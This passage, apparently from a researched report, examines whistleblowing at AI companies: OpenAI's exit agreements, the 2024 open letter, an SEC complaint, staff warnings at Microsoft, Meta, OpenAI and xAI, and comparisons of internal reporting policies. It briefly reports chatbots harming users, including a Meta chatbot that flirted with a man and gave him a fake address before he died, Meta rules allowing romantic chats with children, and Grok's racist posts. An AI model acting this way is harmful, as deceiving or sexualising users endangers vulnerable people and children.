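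Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, later made the stronger accusation that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of the company's practices and how involved he was in them (Fortune, 2025). Markov made the accusation in a court declaration supporting a brief by twelve former employees in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. By then he worked for Anthropic, a competitor, which is a reason for some caution about his account.

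On 23 May 2024 OpenAI wrote to former staff that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not do so, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. Kokotajlo kept his equity. OpenAI also removed the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers and told CNBC that it was "incredibly sorry" for not changing the language sooner.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that the release covered a majority of past employees. OpenAI kept the ban on criticism where it was mutual, meaning that the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. One person who had worked there in 2017 received an email that lifted the ban but not the duty to keep the agreement secret, and he said nothing in public until he had asked for and received permission. The announcement also did not include a promise that critics could take part in future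 equity sales, which Vox had urged OpenAI to make.

### The four requests in the open letter

On 4 June 2024, twelve days after OpenAI's message, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter. According to Time, eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The only current employee to sign by name was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

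*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers know a great deal about the risks of their systems but have only weak duties to tell governments and none to tell the public. It adds that until effective oversight exists, current and former staff are among the few people who can hold the companies to account. It therefore makes four requests, some of which conflict with companies' interest in secrecy far more than others.

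The open letter asks AI companies not to make or enforce agreements that ban risk-related criticism, and not to punish critics by withholding vested equity. This would barely weaken a company's confidentiality, because a separate non-disclosure agreement already protects its secrets, and defamation law gives it a remedy against damaging falsehoods. The company would, however, give up control over its reputation. Because the request covers only risk-related criticism, a company could still forbid former employees from complaining about pay, and the two sides could disagree about whether a given remark was about risk.

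The open letter asked companies to give staff an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent expert body. A report to the board stays within the company, and regulators can keep reports confidential. The independent body raises a more serious objection, since the company would be letting staff send sensitive material to an organisation it does not control. A contract binding that body to secrecy would meet much of this concern, and developers already rely on such terms when they let outside evaluators test their models. The signatories also wanted the anonymity to be verifiable, so that staff would not have to trust the company's assurances. Such anonymity is hard to promise when only a few people know the reported fact.

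The letter asked companies to let staff raise concerns in public, provided that trade secrets were protected. How much staff could disclose would depend on what counts as a trade secret, which the signatories did not specify. US law broadly covers information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. A developer could argue that a failed safety test qualifies, since a rival would learn from it which methods do not work. Staff could then express worry but not give the reason for it. If the term covered only the model's weights and training methods, staff could also tell the public that the model had been found dangerous.

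The signatories asked companies not to retaliate against staff who disclose confidential information after other processes have failed. This conflicts directly with company secrecy, and the signatories limited it in two ways. Staff should not release confidential information unnecessarily, and once an adequate anonymous channel exists, they should use it first. Until then, they would remain free to go to the public. The EU directive sets a similar order, but it adds deadlines and requires reasonable grounds for believing the information is true. The letter contains neither, so an employee could decide alone that the company had had enough time. But if a company could always punish public disclosure, it would have little to fear from ignoring its own channel.

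The letter asked companies for four voluntary commitments, although its signatories doubted that companies would share information voluntarily. A commitment helps an employee in court only if it is legally binding, for example as a term of the employment contract.

Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* observed that the signatories made few specific allegations and suggested that their exit agreements might be why. The agreements' confidentiality terms would explain this better than their ban on criticism, which OpenAI had largely lifted. The letter did not identify a particular product or test for a regulator to investigate.

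### The complaint to the SEC

On 1 July 2024, lawyers for one or more anonymous whistleblowers wrote to the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, urging him to investigate OpenAI's contracts with its employees. The Associated Press' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* reported on the letter after Senator Chuck Grassley's office shared a copy.

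The lawyers relied on an SEC rule against impeding anyone from telling the agency about a possible breach of securities law. The rule reaches privately held companies such as OpenAI, as Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* (2024) explains. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements:

- banned criticism without an exception for reports to the SEC;
- required the company's consent before staff gave confidential information to federal authorities;
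- imposed secrecy on agreements that were themselves unlawful;
- made staff give up the rewards that the law offers to whistleblowers.

If the allegations are correct, the contracts blocked reports to regulators as well as to the public. By then, OpenAI had removed the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers. The lawyers argued that this change should not end the matter, because in 2015 the SEC had sanctioned the engineering company KBR over a similar agreement even though KBR had agreed to correct it.

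In a letter to Altman on 1 August, Grassley (2024) asked whether OpenAI had changed its agreements, how many times since 2023 employees had asked to disclose information to federal authorities, and how many SEC investigations the company had faced. He also cited a Washington Post report in which employees said that OpenAI had rushed the safety testing of GPT-4o to meet a launch date in May. The report appeared on 12 July, about two months after the launch.

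### What has happened since

The SEC does not appear to have ruled publicly on the complaint. It still enforces the rule, but with smaller penalties. In May 2026 it fined the retailer Foot Locker $148,000 for agreements in which 148 former staff gave up their right to whistleblower rewards, one of the practices alleged at OpenAI. Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026) puts this at $1,000 a contract, well below many earlier penalties. At that rate, 500 agreements would cost OpenAI $500,000, a quarter of the equity that Kokotajlo alone had put at risk.

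OpenAI dropped the ban on criticism under pressure from the press and later published a policy on raising concerns. In October 2024, Anthropic similarly promised in its safety framework not to use non-disparagement terms to discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. Companies can withdraw such promises, which is one reason bills in Congress would give AI staff legal protection.

Even a ruling against OpenAI would not help staff who report dangers that break no law, because the SEC's rule protects only communication about possible securities law violations, such as misleading investors about safety testing.

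## Staff reports of harm to users and of discrimination

Unlike the 2024 open letter, four episodes at Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and xAI concern particular products and the people who use them, including children.

### Microsoft's image generator

In December 2023 Shane Jones, an engineering lead who had worked at Microsoft for six years, warned the company about Copilot Designer, an image generator that uses OpenAI's DALL-E 3 model. He had been red-teaming the tool, and according to Windows Central, the images it produced included demons about to eat an infant and Darth Vader standing beside mutilated children.

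He worried most about harmful content that users had not asked for. He gave the example of the prompt "car accident", which produced images including one of women kneeling in their underwear next to a crash. WHDH, a Boston television station, reports that he also criticised Microsoft for marketing the tool as safe, including for children, despite what he said were known risks.

Jones first raised his concerns internally. In January 2024 he also reported weaknesses in DALL-E 3 and, according to Engadget's *Microsoft engineer who raised concerns about Copilot image creator pens letter*, accused Microsoft's lawyers of blocking his attempts to alert the public. He says Microsoft refused his repeated requests to withdraw Copilot Designer until it had better safeguards. On 6 March, after about three months, he wrote to Microsoft's board and to Lina Khan, who then chaired the Federal Trade Commission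 (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency. He posted the FTC letter publicly on LinkedIn.

Microsoft replied that it had recommended its "robust internal reporting channels" to Jones for investigating and fixing the problems (Fortune, 2024). Jones and Microsoft therefore agree that he raised concerns inside the company, but Jones says that three months of doing so had not worked. The harmful pictures are well established, because CNBC produced similar ones, as did Tom's Hardware in *Microsoft engineer begs FTC to stop Copilot's offensive image generator*. The claim about Microsoft's lawyers rests on Jones's word. Later that week, CNBC reported that Microsoft had begun to block some of the prompts CNBC had tried.

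Tom's Hardware had already reported in January, within weeks of Jones's first warning, that AI image generators produced offensive pictures. Jones added evidence that Microsoft knew about the problem and kept the tool on the market.

### Meta's rules for chatbots and children

In August 2025 Reuters published extracts from "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", a 200-page internal Meta guide to which replies were acceptable, written for the people who built and trained the company's chatbots. eWeek's *Meta AI Allowed ‘Romantic or Sensual’ Chats With Children* reports that the guide allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with users who said they were children. It also allowed replies that called a child's body "a work of art" or argued that Black people are "dumber than White people". The guide noted that acceptable replies were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable".

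Nobody has publicly identified the document's source. If it came from a staff member, this was public whistleblowing, but there is no account of when that person first saw the rules or whether they complained to a manager.

Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, according to Global News, which carried the Reuters story. The company said that, within a month of Reuters' first questions, it had removed the passages allowing chatbots to flirt and engage in romantic role-play with children.

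Meta disputes what the passages meant and called their inclusion an error. Senator Edward Markey, in a letter to the company that his office published, found this inexplicable because Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had reportedly approved the document. Meta may be right that nobody intended the rule, since people who approve 200 pages do not necessarily read every example, but three departments would still have reviewed the guide without removing the rule.

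The document shows what Meta's rules allowed, but not how often a chatbot had such a conversation with a child. Deleting a passage from the rules changes the chatbots only if Meta then retrains or filters them to match. There was already evidence that flirtatious chatbots could do harm. PC Gamer describes a cognitively impaired man who died in a fall while hurrying to meet "Big sis Billie", a Meta chatbot that had flirted with him and given him a fake address.

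Markey again urged Meta to keep minors off its chatbots entirely. By October 2025 the FTC had opened an inquiry into how AI chatbots interact with minors, according to Fortune (2025). The inquiry is much broader in scope than Meta's document, and it is unclear how much the disclosure influenced it.

### OpenAI's "adult mode"

In October 2025, Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults. *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier* (Thubron, 2026) reports that OpenAI planned to launch this "adult mode" in the first quarter of 2026 and that Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy, spoke out against it. OpenAI dismissed her in January.

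The Wall Street Journal first reported Beiermeister's dismissal from OpenAI, relying partly on anonymous sources. According to TechSpot, OpenAI's explanation is that a male colleague had accused her of sex discrimination, and that the dismissal was unrelated to any concern she had raised. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague* reports that she told the Journal the allegation was "absolutely false". Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”* adds that she had been on leave just before her dismissal. Her opposition to adult mode and her dismissal are not in dispute, but the public evidence does not settle whether one caused the other.

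Beiermeister is a borderline whistleblower. Her job presumably included judging whether a product was acceptable, so her objections may be the "duty speech" that Ganz and Koch want statutes to cover. Her objections also became public through a newspaper, after she had lost the job.

Other people inside and around OpenAI had similar concerns. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, the Journal reported that the company's age check had at times mistaken about 12% of minors for adults. About 100 million minors use ChatGPT each week, so that error rate would misclassify about 12 million of them. Staff also warned of compulsive use, a drift towards more extreme content and the loss of real relationships.

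In January 2026 OpenAI's advisory board on wellbeing unanimously opposed the plan. One member, referring to users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, said the company risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI had already told the board that it intended to go ahead.

OpenAI postponed the launch of explicit chats in ChatGPT early in March and had put it on hold indefinitely by 26 March. Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) attributes the decision to pushback from staff and investors, and reports that OpenAI wanted to study the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment first. Thubron stresses a commercial reason, the company's shift towards business products, which had also led it to close its video app Sora that week. In September the feature still had no launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia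 liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, describes a version for teenagers, launched in August, with tighter limits on sexual content.

The hold had so many causes that nobody can say how much Beiermeister's opposition contributed. The staff objections as a whole are easier to link to the hold, since they were among the stated reasons for it.

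### The lawsuit over bias in Grok

Devin Kim worked for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, from April 2024 until September 2025. On 9 June 2026 he sued xAI and its owner SpaceX in a California state court under the state's whistleblower protections. Nearly everything known about his case is allegation, because it comes from his lawyers' filing, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026).

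Kim alleges that he began complaining in December 2024, shortly after xAI released an image generator. He told Dan Hendrycks, the company's safety adviser, and Jimmy Ba, a co-founder and Kim's supervisor, that safety work had too few resources. In January 2025 he warned that Grok, xAI's chatbot, could give usable guidance on bombs and biological weapons. Ba allegedly responded to such concerns that "AI safety is useless".

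In June 2025 Kim and Hendrycks began testing Grok for political bias and for differences in how it treated racial groups. Kim says that the early results showed bias and that he told Ba this directly. On 8 July Grok posted praise of Hitler on X and called itself "MechaHitler".

Grok's posts are established fact, but the two sides explain them differently. xAI apologised and blamed "deprecated code" and the extremist views of users on X, according to Mint's *Former xAI engineer claims he was fired for raising safety concerns*. Kim's lawyers say that xAI tried to correct a suspected bias with clumsy instructions instead of retraining the model. If they are right, the attempted correction made Grok's behaviour worse.

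Kim then joined the safety team full time. He says he confirmed that the latest Grok model systematically discriminated against certain racial groups because of its training. In August he sent a written report to the legal department, and Ba received a copy. He later presented the findings to Musk and updated him again on Friday 12 September. Ba dismissed Kim the following Monday, saying that the safety project was "not working out". Kim had planned to present his work to the company's leaders that week.

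According to the complaint, Hendrycks objected by phone during the meeting and later told Kim that Ba had kept changing his reason. Kim's lawyers also allege that xAI wanted to stop Kim's equity from vesting. They say that Musk, unlike Ba, expected proper testing. They allege that in August 2025 Ba misdescribed a coding model to avoid tests that EU law required, until Musk intervened. If so, Musk was the person best placed to act on Kim's findings, but he did not reply when Kim asked for his job back.

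Reuters' *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns* (2026) reports that neither company immediately responded to requests for comment. They do not appear to have answered publicly since, and there appears to have been no ruling on the suit. Kim filed it three days before SpaceX's planned stock-market launch, when bad publicity could do the company the most damage. The timing may have been tactical, but it doesn't affect whether the claims are true.

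Kim's filing contains no test results and does not name the racial groups that Grok allegedly treated worse. If the case reaches discovery, his August report could show what he found and what Ba knew when he dismissed Kim.

Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) describes a global uproar over people using Grok to digitally undress others. According to Thubron, some of the pictures showed minors, some regions banned the tool, and xAI had to change it. Kim's lawyers call his concerns "remarkably prescient" because of this scandal. However, as the filing describes it, his December 2024 complaint, which followed the release of an image generator, was about a lack of staff and support and did not predict this abuse. In a separate case, women whom Grok users depicted in sexual situations are suing, and Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused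 Or Transferred* reports that a federal judge in California refused to pause the case or move it to Texas.

### Why company data can show these harms first

People usually cannot tell when a biased system has harmed them, as with the women who missed Facebook's job advertisements. Suppose employers use a chatbot to sort job applications, and it recommends 50% of qualified applicants from one group but only 45% of equally qualified applicants from another. It rejects 55 of every 100 qualified applicants from the second group, but would have rejected 50 of them without the bias. A rejected applicant from that group therefore has about a 9% chance (5 in 55) of having lost out because of the bias, which is too low for any single applicant to prove discrimination.

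A standard statistical test would need about 1,560 applicants from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap. A company can easily produce that many results by running the model on thousands of applications that differ only in the applicant's name.

Outsiders can run the same experiment on a released product, as journalists did with Microsoft's image generator. Independent researchers could in principle test Kim's claim about Grok this way. Staff have the advantage when a model is unreleased or when the test needs private information about users, such as their real age.

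OpenAI's age check is an example of the second kind. A parent who discovers that ChatGPT has treated a 14-year-old as an adult knows that the check can fail, but not how often. Whether it fails for one child in eight or one in 100,000 matters a great deal to the public, and measuring the rate requires a large group of users whose ages the company already knows. Even the company's own figure depends on what its test measures. The Next Web (2026) gives an error rate of about 10% and applies it to all users. The risk to children depends only on how many minors pass as adults, and a check could miss many of them while mislabeling few users overall.

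Some harms are too rare for a small test to detect reliably. If a chatbot makes a sexual remark in one of every 1,000 conversations with a child, a journalist who holds 100 such conversations has about a 10% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.999^100). A company whose chatbot holds a million such conversations will have about 1,000 examples on its servers, but will find them only if somebody looks.

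Harm to children is also often private. KQED reports a woman's allegation that her father used Grok to make sexual images of her as a minor. The images never appeared on X, so nobody monitoring the network could have counted them. Children may not recognise that a conversation is harmful, or may be too ashamed to mention it.

Internal documents can also reveal intent. Meta's content standards classed romantic chatbot messages to children as acceptable. Outside testing could not have established this, and a parent who found such a message would probably have assumed that the software had malfunctioned.

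### How early the warnings came

| Company | First known internal warning | On the market by then? | Public disclosure | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | December 2023 | Yes | March 2024 | Blocked some prompts but kept the tool available |
| Meta | Unknown | Unknown | August 2025 | Removed passages on romance with children |
| OpenAI | By January 2026 | No | Early 2026 | Put the feature on hold |
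| xAI | December 2024 on safety, June 2025 on bias | Yes | June 2026 | Nothing publicly linked to Kim's reports |

OpenAI was the only company to receive the warnings before the product's release, and the only one to hold back the whole feature. Stopping was also easiest for OpenAI, because it had no users of adult mode to disappoint and did not have to admit that it had hurt anyone, whereas Microsoft would have had to withdraw a tool that people were already using.

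If Kim's account is accurate, his warning about bias preceded the Hitler posts by a month at most. That would count as early detection of a worse problem, but the warning did not prevent it. The public learned of his findings 11 months after the posts, through a lawsuit about his dismissal. Earlier disclosure could have helped anyone using Grok to make decisions about people, such as screening job applicants.

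Jones spent about three months trying to persuade Microsoft internally, and the company began blocking prompts within days of his public letter. Meta deleted its passages after a reporter's questions, before the article appeared. In both cases press attention produced quick but limited action. Jones wanted Microsoft to withdraw the tool, but the company kept it available, and Markey wanted Meta to keep minors away from its chatbots entirely.

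These episodes do not show that internal reports usually fail, because Jones's case, and probably Kim's, would never have become public if their companies had quietly fixed the problems they reported. When an engineer finds a biased result and the company quickly retrains the model, journalists and courts have nothing to examine, and the company has little reason to publicize the fix because that would reveal the original fault.

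## How AI companies' internal reporting channels compare

Microsoft answered Shane Jones's public letter by pointing to its "robust internal reporting channels". Outsiders can judge such a claim only if they know who reads a report, who investigates it and what the whistleblower hears back. In October 2024, OpenAI became the first frontier developer to publish its internal reporting policy. Anthropic followed in December 2025 with a policy that covers only breaches of its safety framework. The other leading developers have published a few passages or nothing.

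### OpenAI's policy of 2024

Five months after the press exposed its exit agreements, OpenAI (2024) published a three-page Raising Concerns Policy. Staff could take a concern to a manager, human resources, the legal team or the Integrity Line, a 24-hour service that accepts anonymous reports. OpenAI (2026) dates the line to April 2024, shortly before the press reports.

OpenAI handled a report differently depending on whether it alleged a broken rule. For example, a tester might believe that the company was about to release a model after too little red-teaming. If the release broke a law or a company policy, the report counted as misconduct and OpenAI would investigate it, with some kinds of case going directly to the board's audit committee. If the release broke no rule, the report counted as a disagreement with a business decision, a category that expressly included product launches. OpenAI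 would then refer it to the team responsible for the subject, which might well be the team that had planned the release.

OpenAI's reporting policy set no deadlines. People who gave their names might receive feedback, case by case. The policy forbade staff to try to identify anyone who reported anonymously. It also asked people who raised concerns not to investigate, because they might compromise the company's inquiry. An employee who followed that request would have found it harder to meet the European Court of Human Rights' expectation that people check their information before making it public.

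AIWI reviewed OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy with a group of specialists, including Wim Vandekerckhove, who convened the work on ISO 37002, the international standard for internal whistleblowing systems. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lists seven weaknesses that would probably deter well-informed staff. One is that the legal team, whose duty is to protect the company, received reports. Another is that the promise not to retaliate may not bind OpenAI, because standard US employment contracts let employers dismiss people at will. AIWI also credited OpenAI for publishing its policy at all, and thought companies with secret policies were unlikely to have stronger ones.

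### How OpenAI handles a report now

In January 2026 OpenAI (2026) replaced the document with a 13-page version. The company told AIWI that it had begun the revision before receiving AIWI's criticism. AIWI judged that the new version at least partly met 8 of its 13 recommendations.

The largest change is a separate category of "AI safety concerns". It covers any good-faith worry that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, third parties or society, so staff can report dangers that break no law. Examples include biased outputs, gaps in red-teaming and breaches of OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI expects staff to raise these concerns in ordinary discussion, but staff can take them at any time to the Compliance team or the Integrity Line, which Compliance manages.

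OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days, checks for conflicts of interest and assigns an investigator, usually from compliance, employee relations or security. The investigator collects documents, interviews people and decides whether someone broke a law or a policy, then settles the outcome and any discipline with human resources and the relevant manager. OpenAI promises an update within 30 days of the report unless there are extenuating circumstances. In some cases, including those that involve retaliation, it may contact the reporter again 30 to 45 days after closing the case. This follow-up would miss retaliation that happens later, for instance at an annual pay review.

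Safety concerns take a different route. Compliance consults experts to find out whether the right people made the decision and had enough information. It can close the matter on that basis or take it to senior leaders, the internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI stresses that this is not a formal investigation.

If the worried tester used this route today, Compliance would ask who approved the release and what they knew about the testing. That would catch a bad result that never reached the people in charge, but it would do little about leaders who saw the result and accepted the risk. The two-day and 30-day deadlines appear only in the misconduct procedure. For safety concerns, OpenAI promises to tell the reporter when the review is over, and the policy does not hold back a release in the meantime.

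OpenAI says it uses the lighter procedure because such concerns need a lot of context and people can disagree in good faith. This is reasonable, since researchers at a frontier developer argue about risk constantly and formally investigating every argument would be unworkable. But the policy offers no appeal, so a reporter who thinks Compliance has misjudged the matter must either drop it or go outside the company.

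OpenAI's Integrity Line lets Compliance exchange messages with a reporter without learning who it is, and OpenAI says it has no access to data that would reveal the sender. The new policy text no longer includes the earlier ban on trying to identify anonymous reporters. The technical safeguard does not make up for this when so few people know the reported fact that the report itself could reveal who sent it. Outside the European Union, the policy also does not require Compliance to get a named reporter's consent before sharing the name with others who need to know it.

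OpenAI's Compliance team decides which reports to pass on to the board. It may notify the audit committee of serious allegations, but neither that step nor a referral to the Safety and Security Committee is automatic. OpenAI said that staff can report to a board member or committee in a survey for the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly assessment of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks. However, OpenAI's policy does not list the board among the recipients of reports. The Institute gave OpenAI full marks for a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, whereas AIWI found no commitment to one.

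OpenAI's policy lets staff report to any outside authority without telling the company, and names the SEC, Congress and the California attorney general's hotline. This largely meets the objections in the 2024 complaint to the SEC, but AIWI notes that the policy does not promise the monthly updates that California now requires from developers' anonymous channels. OpenAI lists leaks to the media as misconduct, and describes limited protection for public disclosure only in an appendix for the European Union. Its confidentiality agreements still forbid current and former staff to reveal trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures. In October 2026 it dismissed three safety researchers, accusing them of mishandling sensitive information. They dispute the accusation.

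OpenAI's policy largely excludes former employees. It covers people who work for the company or provide services to it, and only the European appendix extends its protections to those who have left. Most of the OpenAI signatories of the 2024 open letter had already left the company.

### Anthropic's channel for breaches of its safety framework

Anthropic's published policy covers suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to AIWI, reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who in December 2025 was Jared Kaplan, and reports about that officer go to Anthropic's president. Staff can report anonymously through the hotline company NAVEX. Board members can also use the channel, and it seems that research partners, such as the organisations that evaluate Anthropic's models, can too.

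The Responsible Scaling Officer can act on a breach quickly, which helps early detection. But this officer helps run the framework, so many reports will concern the officer's own work, even if they don't accuse the officer of anything. The president is a senior executive too. The Future of Life Institute gave the 2026 version of the policy 10 out of 10 for the independence and expertise of its investigators, 5 for the impartiality of the person who receives reports, and 0 for a separate channel for complaints about senior executives. Neither assessment makes clear how much the board learns.

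Anthropic told the Institute that its February 2026 revision added reporting channels and a way for staff to ask informally whether something might be a breach. Informal questions are useful because Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is long and changes often. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, only months after the reporting policy was matched to version 3.0. The Institute criticises version 3.0 for weakening Anthropic's commitment to pause development. Each time Anthropic loosens the framework, it also narrows what staff can report as a breach, so an employee who thinks the company should pause may no longer be able to cite a broken commitment.

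The Institute gave the policy no points on acknowledging reports within a week, giving feedback within three months or allowing an appeal. It gave full marks for explaining how to report to outside authorities and for protecting people who report that the company deceived its evaluators. Reporters therefore have fairly good information about reporting outside the company but don't know how long to wait for an internal response before doing so.

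Everything outside the framework falls under a separate internal policy, which Anthropic has not published. The company says the policy covers breaches of the law, of company policies and of its standards. In its 2025 survey answers, it said staff could also report credible safety concerns even if no specific rule had been broken, but outsiders cannot check how it handles these reports. An Anthropic researcher who found that a model treated racial groups differently, as Devin Kim says he did at xAI, would probably have to rely on this policy.

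### Companies that keep their policies private

Google DeepMind relies on the code of conduct of its parent company, Google, which lists ways to raise a concern and forbids retaliation against employees and the wider workforce. In 2025, Google gave the Future of Life Institute more detail than it has published. It said that it acknowledges reports within 7 days, gives updates within 30 and reaches an outcome within 90, and that staff may take the matter to its leaders and to regulators if it misses a deadline. These are the strongest terms any of the developers has described, but nobody outside the company can compare them with the policy itself.

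Meta's code of conduct mentions a Whistleblower and Complaint Policy, which Meta shares with its personnel but not with the public. In 2026 Meta told the Institute that it was developing a further procedure for reporting breaches of its safety framework and catastrophic risks. Staff would be able to report anonymously, and every report would go to an internal governance team, the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk. The chief AI officer would be able to stop a release, but would also have a strong interest in going ahead with it.

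xAI has stated publicly that its staff can warn government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. Its 2025 survey answers describe a thin internal system. The policy expressly covered only breaches of laws and regulations, set no deadlines and had no specific technical measures to protect anonymous reporters. Staff could report to a manager, to human resources or to the legal department, and the compliance and legal function oversaw the process. Nothing in those answers would have stopped a report to the legal department from reaching the reporter's own supervisor, as Kim alleges his did.

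The French developer Mistral says it has a formal whistleblower policy and an anonymous channel for users to report problems or fraud. The Institute found no public copy of the policy. The EU directive requires Mistral to run an internal channel once it has 50 workers, so the company probably has a procedure but keeps it secret.

The Institute found no public whistleblowing policy at the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Alibaba's code of ethics tells employees to report breaches to a compliance officer and forbids retaliation. In 2021 an Alibaba employee publicly accused her manager and a client of sexual assault. The Institute says the company had ignored her internal complaints. Alibaba dismissed the manager, but later that year it also dismissed the employee for "spreading false information", along with ten colleagues who had publicised the case inside the company.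 No comparable cases are on record at DeepSeek or Z.ai, which could mean that none occurred or that nobody felt able to speak.

### The Future of Life Institute's scores

The Institute has scored these policies three times, on 29 criteria worth up to 10 points each. The criteria fall into five groups:

- the reporting channels, and who may use them;
- protection against retaliation;
- the conduct of investigations;
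- the management of the system, such as training and record-keeping;
- provisions specific to AI safety.

The assessment draws its criteria from ISO 37002, guidelines of the International Chamber of Commerce and the EU directive, and adds its own criteria for AI. Each group of criteria counts for a fifth of the total. The table gives the Future of Life Institute's averages for July 2025 and December 2025 (Future of Life Institute, 2025), and the averages from the 2026 index.

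| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.44 | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.54 | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | 3.56 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Meta | 2.44 | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| xAI | 2.32 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Alibaba | not scored | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mistral | not scored | not scored | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu AI) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In July 2025 the Institute also gave ISO 37002 a score of 8.35. The July 2025 figures predate Anthropic's published policy and OpenAI's revision, so they no longer describe either company. The comparison with ISO 37002 was also slightly uneven, because the standard has no provisions on AI and the Institute left the AI criteria out of its average. Without those criteria, the companies' averages are 3.4 for OpenAI, 3.0 for Meta, 1.9 for Anthropic, 1.8 for Google DeepMind and 1.4 for xAI. All of them remain far below the standard, but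 Meta moves clearly ahead of Anthropic, which had tied with Meta because it protects people who report breaches of its safety framework.

The Institute gives 0 wherever it has no information, so its scores measure disclosure as much as quality. Google DeepMind's average more than tripled between July and December 2025, although Google still had not published its policy. Most of the rise probably came from its answers to the Institute's survey. Fortune (2025) reported that Max Tegmark, who heads the Institute, named Google's openness about its policy as an improvement. Meta's average more than doubled in the edition for which it answered the survey. The Institute gave Meta 8 out of 10 for AI provisions, even though Meta said it was still developing its procedure for breaches of its safety framework.

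Companies may score lower on protecting public disclosure once an assessor can check their policies. In December 2025 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each got 10 for protecting staff who responsibly go to the media as a last resort. All three had said in the survey that they fully protected disclosure to outside parties. In 2026, with Anthropic's policy public and OpenAI's revised, the Institute gave Anthropic 0 and OpenAI 5, while Google kept its 10. A stricter reading of the criterion may explain part of the fall, but Google's claim is the only one of the three still supported mainly by the company's own statements.

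The order of the top three companies means little. In 2026 the Institute gave OpenAI 0 for anonymous two-way contact, although OpenAI's policy describes it and scored 10 the year before. If it had scored 10 again, OpenAI's average would have been about 5.6 instead of 5.4, level with Google and 0.1 points behind Anthropic.

Separately from these scores, the Institute examines how companies treat people who speak up. It judges Meta's policy reasonable but undermined by the way Meta enforces a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy who wrote a critical memoir. An emergency arbitration ruling bars her from promoting the book, and she faces fines of $50,000 for each breach. Meta says she broke an agreement she signed when she left. A Google DeepMind engineer claims in a UK employment tribunal that Google dismissed him unfairly after he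 protested against its military AI work for Israel. Google disputes his account.

### The campaign to make companies publish

AIWI launched a campaign in July 2025, backed by more than 35 signatories, to persuade AI companies to open their whistleblowing systems to scrutiny. AIWI's *AI Companies* sets out three levels of transparency. A company is at level 0 if it only states that it has a policy, forbids retaliation in general terms and gives a contact address. To reach level 1, it must publish the whole policy, including who can report, what they can report, who investigates, how long each stage takes, how to appeal and whether staff can enforce the policy's promises. Level 2 adds evidence of how the system works in practice, such as the number of reports, their outcomes, complaints of retaliation and staff surveys on trust.

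The ratings measure only what a company has made public. A company can reach level 1 by publishing a poor policy, and level 2 by publishing figures that show its whistleblowers are unhappy. When the campaign began, only OpenAI, of the six companies rated, was at level 1. After Anthropic published its policy in December 2025, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral still had no published policy, and no company had reached level 2. In January 2026 AIWI announced a fuller assessment of OpenAI's new policy against international standards and California law.

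AIWI argues that companies have little to lose by publishing their reporting procedures, because these contain no trade secrets. Manufacturers such as ASML, Tata Steel and Heineken already publish theirs. In interviews, AIWI found that many people at AI companies did not know or understand their employer's system. One respondent to its anonymous survey wrote that even asking about the procedures felt uncomfortable. Employees can read a published procedure at home without asking for it or alerting anyone.

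One AI company responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that Karl Koch, AIWI's founder, declined to name the company because he was still trying to work with it. He said AIWI had offered to help the company before and after the launch. The company's reasons are unknown. It may have objected to outsiders canvassing its staff about internal procedures, which would be more understandable than wanting to keep the procedures secret. Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, did not answer Transformer's questions about whether they would publish.

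Companies have been more open about their objections to legislation. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that the laws could expose trade secrets. That concern applies to what a whistleblower might reveal, but it is a weak reason for companies not to publish their rules for receiving internal reports.

### Policies without outcome data

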